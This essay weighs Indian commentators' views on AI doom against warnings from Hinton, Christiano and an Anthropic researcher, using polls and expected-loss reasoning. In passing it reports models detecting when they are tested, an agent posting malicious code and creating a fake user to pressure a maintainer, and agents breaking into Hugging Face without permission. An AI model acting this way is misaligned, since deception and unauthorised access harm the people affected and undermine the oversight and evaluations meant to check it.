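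Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) reports that he later put the odds of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20%. He was 75 when he left and could afford to retire, so the financial sacrifice was probably modest, but he was also casting doubt on his own life's work. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he admitted at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people.

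The Spectator columnist counts Hinton among the new prophets filling the gap left by climate campaigners. Hinton has become much more famous since he began warning about AI, so the idea that he is seeking status is not absurd. But he had already won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and hardly needed to reinvent himself.

Jacob Coxon's financial loss was clearer. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 and that this was not a marketing stunt. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been there four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

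Coxon's testimony is also more limited than the reaction to it suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had seen for himself that models detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Doyle adds that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next ten years at over 10%. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so a sceptic could call this marketing as well. But if "our product is safe" and "our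 product may kill you and we have no plan" both count as advertising, no statement by an employee could count against the marketing theory.

Paul Christiano gave the most alarming forecast of the three. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* telling the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

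That would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The line under Wells's headline was "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than Christiano's, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below one half. This exaggeration gives some support to Joseph's remark about people as conductors of half-truths.

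Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He expected the security work to take months, possibly a year. A board member who wanted to promote OpenAI would not normally ask it to stop improving its product. Christiano also admitted that few people shared his view, so good manners do not explain why he voiced it. He has some interest in voicing it because he leads a research group whose subject matters more if he is right, but that interest is weak, since he could earn far more by building AI.

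A sceptic can accept that all three are sincere and still disbelieve them. Giving up money shows that a person believes something, but people have given up far more for false beliefs. The scientists who reported seeing N-rays, which turned out not to exist, were also sincere. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. A columnist in The Japan Times (2024) regards end-of-the-world obsessions as "social phenomena not rational analyses".

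This reply is better than the accusation of bad faith, and closer to Joseph's theory about influence. AI safety researchers often know one another, read the same books and work at the same few companies. People who already fear AI are also more likely to choose that work. So nobody should treat Hinton, Coxon and Christiano as three independent witnesses and raise the odds sixfold for each. AI companies also employ thousands of people, and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were imaginary.

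A list of catastrophes that did not happen is weak evidence of a mania. Nuclear weapons exist and work, and they may have gone unused for so long partly because people took the danger seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, cited cooperation on nuclear risk as a model in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

A mania is also a poorer explanation when other people can check the evidence, as with X-rays. Field recounts that in Toronto, Christiano described a test the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human who maintained the project got in its way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. One deceitful agent does not justify a coin-flip forecast, since many steps separate it from machines that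 no army could stop. But anyone can assess the incident without deciding why Christiano brought it up.

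## How his view compares with other Indian commentary

Mint, which carries Joseph's column, has also published Indian writers who take AI doom seriously, including V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser. In May 2023 he and Aparajita Tripathi wrote that humans were survivors and would probably outlive the predicted doomsday. In *Artificial vs human intelligence* that August, Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) sounded less sure. The film *Oppenheimer* had just come out, and its director, Christopher Nolan, had said that AI experts felt they were having their own Oppenheimer moment.

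A film is not evidence of what AI can do, so Joseph could use this as an example of how alarm spreads. But their main argument is that even a very unlikely cataclysm deserves serious attention because the expected loss is so large, and that argument does not depend on the film.

### A small chance of a very large loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The world has about 8.3 billion people. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a thousand, then:

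Expected deaths = 0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

That is about as many people as die on the world's roads in seven years, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Joseph's point about speed does little to weaken this argument. In the earlier example, learning that a claim had spread fast cut its chance of being true roughly in half. Halving a one-in-a-thousand chance still leaves more than 4 million expected deaths. To refute the argument, Joseph would have to show that the chance is close to zero, which he cannot do by pointing to how fast a rumour spreads.

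The weak point is the probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine it. Insiders share personal guesses, which they call p(doom), but they variously define doom as extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99% or more.

The argument also works for made-up disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,300 expected deaths, so anyone who invents a terrible enough story could demand attention for it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Nageswaran and Tripathi therefore need evidence from studying AI that it is more dangerous than an invented disaster.

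Even so, their argument answers part of Joseph's case. He wrote that he does not take any hype seriously, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be worth taking seriously whether or not people hyped it. The argument doesn't answer his explanation of why he is not scared, because he could accept all of it and stay calm, just as a person can insure a house against fire without lying awake over it.

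The economist Sudipto Mundle sets an even lower bar for action. In *Can we hope to restrain the five horsemen of an AI apocalypse?*, Mundle (2026) wrote about Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who run the leading American and British AI labs. He treated it as an open question whether AI leads to utopia or dystopia, and argued that the mere possibility of dystopia requires the world to set up guardrails. As stated, that bar is too low, since almost anything is possible.

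Mundle is more persuasive about who must agree to the guardrails. He wants all the major AI powers to agree to them, and he sees the contest between the United States and China as central to whether competition ends in catastrophe. If only one of them accepted limits, the other could carry on and take the lead. This reasoning does not depend on how many people are afraid or why. His column appeared in Mint less than eight weeks after Joseph's.

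### Failed predictions of doom

Swaminathan Aiyar, an economic journalist and longtime columnist, is as calm about AI as Joseph, but for a different reason. In The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), he argued that earlier predictions of doom had not come true because people and markets adapted. He repeated the argument the next day in The Times of India's *Will humans triumph over errant AI just like Ram did over Ravan?* (2025), whose title refers to the prince who defeats a demon king in the Ramayana.

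One of his examples is the bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich, an American biologist, had predicted that a growing population would run short of food and raw materials. Simon, an economist, thought human ingenuity would keep materials cheap. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth of each of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals' inflation-adjusted prices were higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were lower, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

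Simon was partly lucky in his dates, since he would have lost over many other ten-year periods in the twentieth century. But he had a good explanation for why shortages tend to correct themselves. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more of it and manufacturers find substitutes, such as optical fibre for telephone cables. AI seems to have no equivalent of this price rise. No market signal rises steadily as a system gets closer to escaping human control, and people cannot adapt after an extinction.

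Aiyar's other examples are weaker. He lists nuclear winter among the predictions that did not materialise, but scientists predicted it would follow a nuclear war, and there has been none to test the prediction. He rightly says that genetic engineering overcame the fears it first aroused, but leading researchers halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safety rules. The episode supports Mundle's case for guardrails at least as well as it supports optimism.

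A long run of failed predictions is still some comfort. The French mathematician Laplace proposed that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If 20 predictions of doom have failed, the next has a 1/22 chance of coming true, or about 4.5%. Applying the rule here assumes that the forecaster starts with no knowledge and that AI is the same sort of threat as overpopulation, and both assumptions are doubtful. But it shows that an unbroken run of failures can leave a chance far higher than one in a thousand.

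Aiyar argues from history and Joseph from psychology. Aiyar compares forecasts with what happened, so a critic can dispute his examples. Joseph looks at how beliefs spread, so he would reach the same conclusion about a danger nobody had ever faced. Aiyar is calm because he thinks people are ingenious, while Joseph is calm because he thinks they are gullible. Aiyar does accept that AI brings new problems, including disinformation and misuse.

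### Colonisation, jobs and language

Chetan Bhagat, one of India's best-selling novelists, thought India should worry about Western dominance through AI rather than a takeover by AI itself. In *The real AIpocalypse*, Bhagat (2023) wrote that Western firms had built ChatGPT largely from English-language material, so it leaned towards a Western view of the world, and that India would suffer "digital colonization" if it relied on such systems. He wanted India to design its own chips and train its own models, and considered advanced chip facilities almost as important as roads and airports.

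Bhagat accepted that machines could in theory take control, since he saw no limit to how far an intelligent system might improve itself, but he called a takeover improbable for now. One of his reasons was that humans are moody and cannot resist a plate of hot jalebis, a syrupy fried sweet, and that nobody had yet built "Artificial Stupidity". This explains why a machine would be a poor copy of a person, but a machine would not need human moods or cravings to take power.

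His other, better reason is that intelligence is not power. If it were, he wrote, nerdy professors would rule the world, and machines will have power only if humans hand it over. But people hand it over for convenience all the time, whenever they give an AI agent their passwords. And OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone's permission.

Vivek Kaul, an economic commentator, distrusts the excitement about AI as much as Joseph does, but his distrust does not reassure him. In *Will AI destroy jobs?*, he expects the effects to be gradual until about the end of the decade and possibly profound after that. He answers the optimists' claim that new technology always creates new jobs by pointing to the Industrial Revolution, when real blue-collar wages in Britain almost halved between 1755 and 1802 and did not recover until 1820. The working year grew from about 2,760 hours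 to 3,366 over roughly the same period. New jobs came with the railways, but too late for two or three generations of workers.

For India, Kaul points to the computer services companies that have given millions of graduates their first job. The five largest together added only 2,505 employees in 2025, after losing nearly as many the year before. He suggests AI as one possible explanation, and weak demand from foreign clients could be another.

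Kaul also quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote that hype "doesn't need to be true to have huge impacts". This seriously weakens Joseph's case for calm about professional obsolescence. Junior copywriters are still out of work if a company stops hiring them because its chief executive believes an exaggerated story about AI.

The novelist Arundhati Roy comes closest to Joseph in her suspicion of the people giving the warnings. In *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026), written a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, she argues that warnings like his and Geoffrey Hinton's work like a fireworks display, making the companies look powerful, which will help their valuations when they sell shares to the public. She does not accuse the executives of faking their concern, and notes that some have built bunkers.

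As evidence, Roy names two critics whom the executives did not rush to discuss. Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019 after opposing its work on vision software for American drones. Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Roy suggests these critics worried the industry more because their charges were specific. She may be right, though far fewer people were paying attention to AI in 2020. Either way, AI can do harm now and also endanger everyone later.

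Roy's deepest worry is about language. Professors now distrust student essays, and publishers are suspicious of new writers. She fears that society will lose its coherence if people can no longer tell whether a person wrote what they are reading. She expects readers to call this a moral panic and wonders herself whether it is one. Joseph and Roy both think AI's creativity is fake, but only Roy sees that as a threat, because a good fake makes readers doubt genuine writing too.

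### Sharma's complacent public

Joseph found the fear of AI so widespread in India that people professed it out of good manners. Six months later, the economist and columnist Mihir Sharma saw almost the opposite. Writing in Business Standard in September 2026, he found "a remarkable complacency", was surprised that worry about AI did not already fill people's lives, and gave three reasons why it should.

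Sharma began by arguing that steam, electricity and computers all eventually raised the pay of moderately skilled office workers, whereas AI threatens to push them out of the workforce and upset the social order. He cites United Nations figures showing that manufacturing employment worldwide rose from 448 million in 2015 to 477 million in 2022, despite fears a few years ago that robots would replace factory workers. He uses them to argue that AI is a new kind of threat, because it endangers office workers more than factory workers. Aiyar could use the same figures to add the fear of factory robots to his list of failed predictions.

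Sharma then argued that the printing press and mass media gave artists a bigger audience, but that AI may replace them. He and Joseph are equally rude about people who enjoy AI's work. Joseph said that only the uncreative are impressed, and Sharma said that it has already won over people with no aesthetic sensibility, including a depressing share of anyone's Facebook friends. But Joseph denied that AI is creative at all, whereas Sharma found most AI-made film trailers unwatchable but a few superb, and he expects the machines to keep climbing "the accomplishment ladder".

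This leads Sharma to predict that once creative people realise AI threatens them, their alarm will spread through the songs, books and shows everyone else consumes, because they shape the stories a society tells about itself. Joseph also has a theory of influence, but Sharma's is more detailed because he explains who would spread the fear and why. If Sharma is right, the level of public alarm depends partly on whose jobs are at risk. His theory also implies that Joseph, as a novelist and screenwriter, should be among the first to become alarmed.

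Sharma's last reason is that AI's owners and creators, who know it best, fear it most, whereas James Watt did not sell the steam engine by warning people about it. This is partly true, since several heads of the big companies signed the extinction statement, but Yann LeCun knows AI as well as they do and dismisses such fears.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced mixed results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts poll, which produced the median estimate of 5%, replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI scientists, declined because he thought many of the questions took the doomers' point of view. When another team asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control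 AI threatening human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

These results are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. But neither survey compares researchers with the public, so neither can confirm that the people who know most about AI fear it most.

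Like Sharma, the university administrator Chinmay Pandya found the public too relaxed. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, shortly before Joseph's column, Pandya told ETV Bharat that the deeper existential questions were not getting enough attention. He said people need not listen to him, but they should listen to Hinton.

### What surveys of Indians show

Joseph and Sharma were both giving impressions, which polls can partly check. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 Indians online and found that nearly 80% were excited about AI and 63% were anxious. Those figures add up to about 143%, so about 43% or more of the sample must have been both. About 80% also thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

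All 1,000 respondents came from the top tier of India's consumer classification, which ranks households by the education of the main earner and the goods they own. They probably resemble the readers of Mint and Business Standard, and so the people who keep telling Joseph to be scared. He is right that fear is common among them. Since 63% admitted to anxiety in an online questionnaire, with nobody watching, decorum cannot fully explain it. But he missed the excitement, which is even more common. Sharma overlooked the anxiety, though a mostly excited public does look complacent to someone who expects disaster.

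Other surveys of Indians show the same mixture. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that 78% were concerned about bad outcomes from AI, but only 22% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a Forrester survey in which 45% of respondents in India's big cities called AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36% of Australians and 28% of Singaporeans. None of these questions mentioned extinction, so the answers don't show how many Indians believe in AI doom.

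Fear of AI is less common outside the cities and the affluent classes. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds* reports that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, against about half of adults in countries such as Japan and the United States. Some 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate it, the highest share of any country surveyed. Awareness has probably grown since then, but fear of AI cannot be rampant among people who have barely heard of it. Joseph's description suits his own circle, but Sharma's is more accurate for India as a whole, although much of what he calls complacency may be unfamiliarity.

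### What only Joseph argues

These writers share many of Joseph's views on AI. Bhagat and Aiyar doubt that machines will take over, Kaul and Roy distrust the hype, and Roy also asks how some people benefit from the warnings. But they are a handful of people writing in English, and most Indians read their news in other languages, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider Indian opinion.

Joseph is the only one of these commentators who treats the speed at which a fear spreads as evidence against it. The others argue from matters outside believers' psychology, such as metal prices, wages, chip factories or the number of people an extinction would kill. Joseph began with the fact that he was not scared and explained it with a theory about other people.
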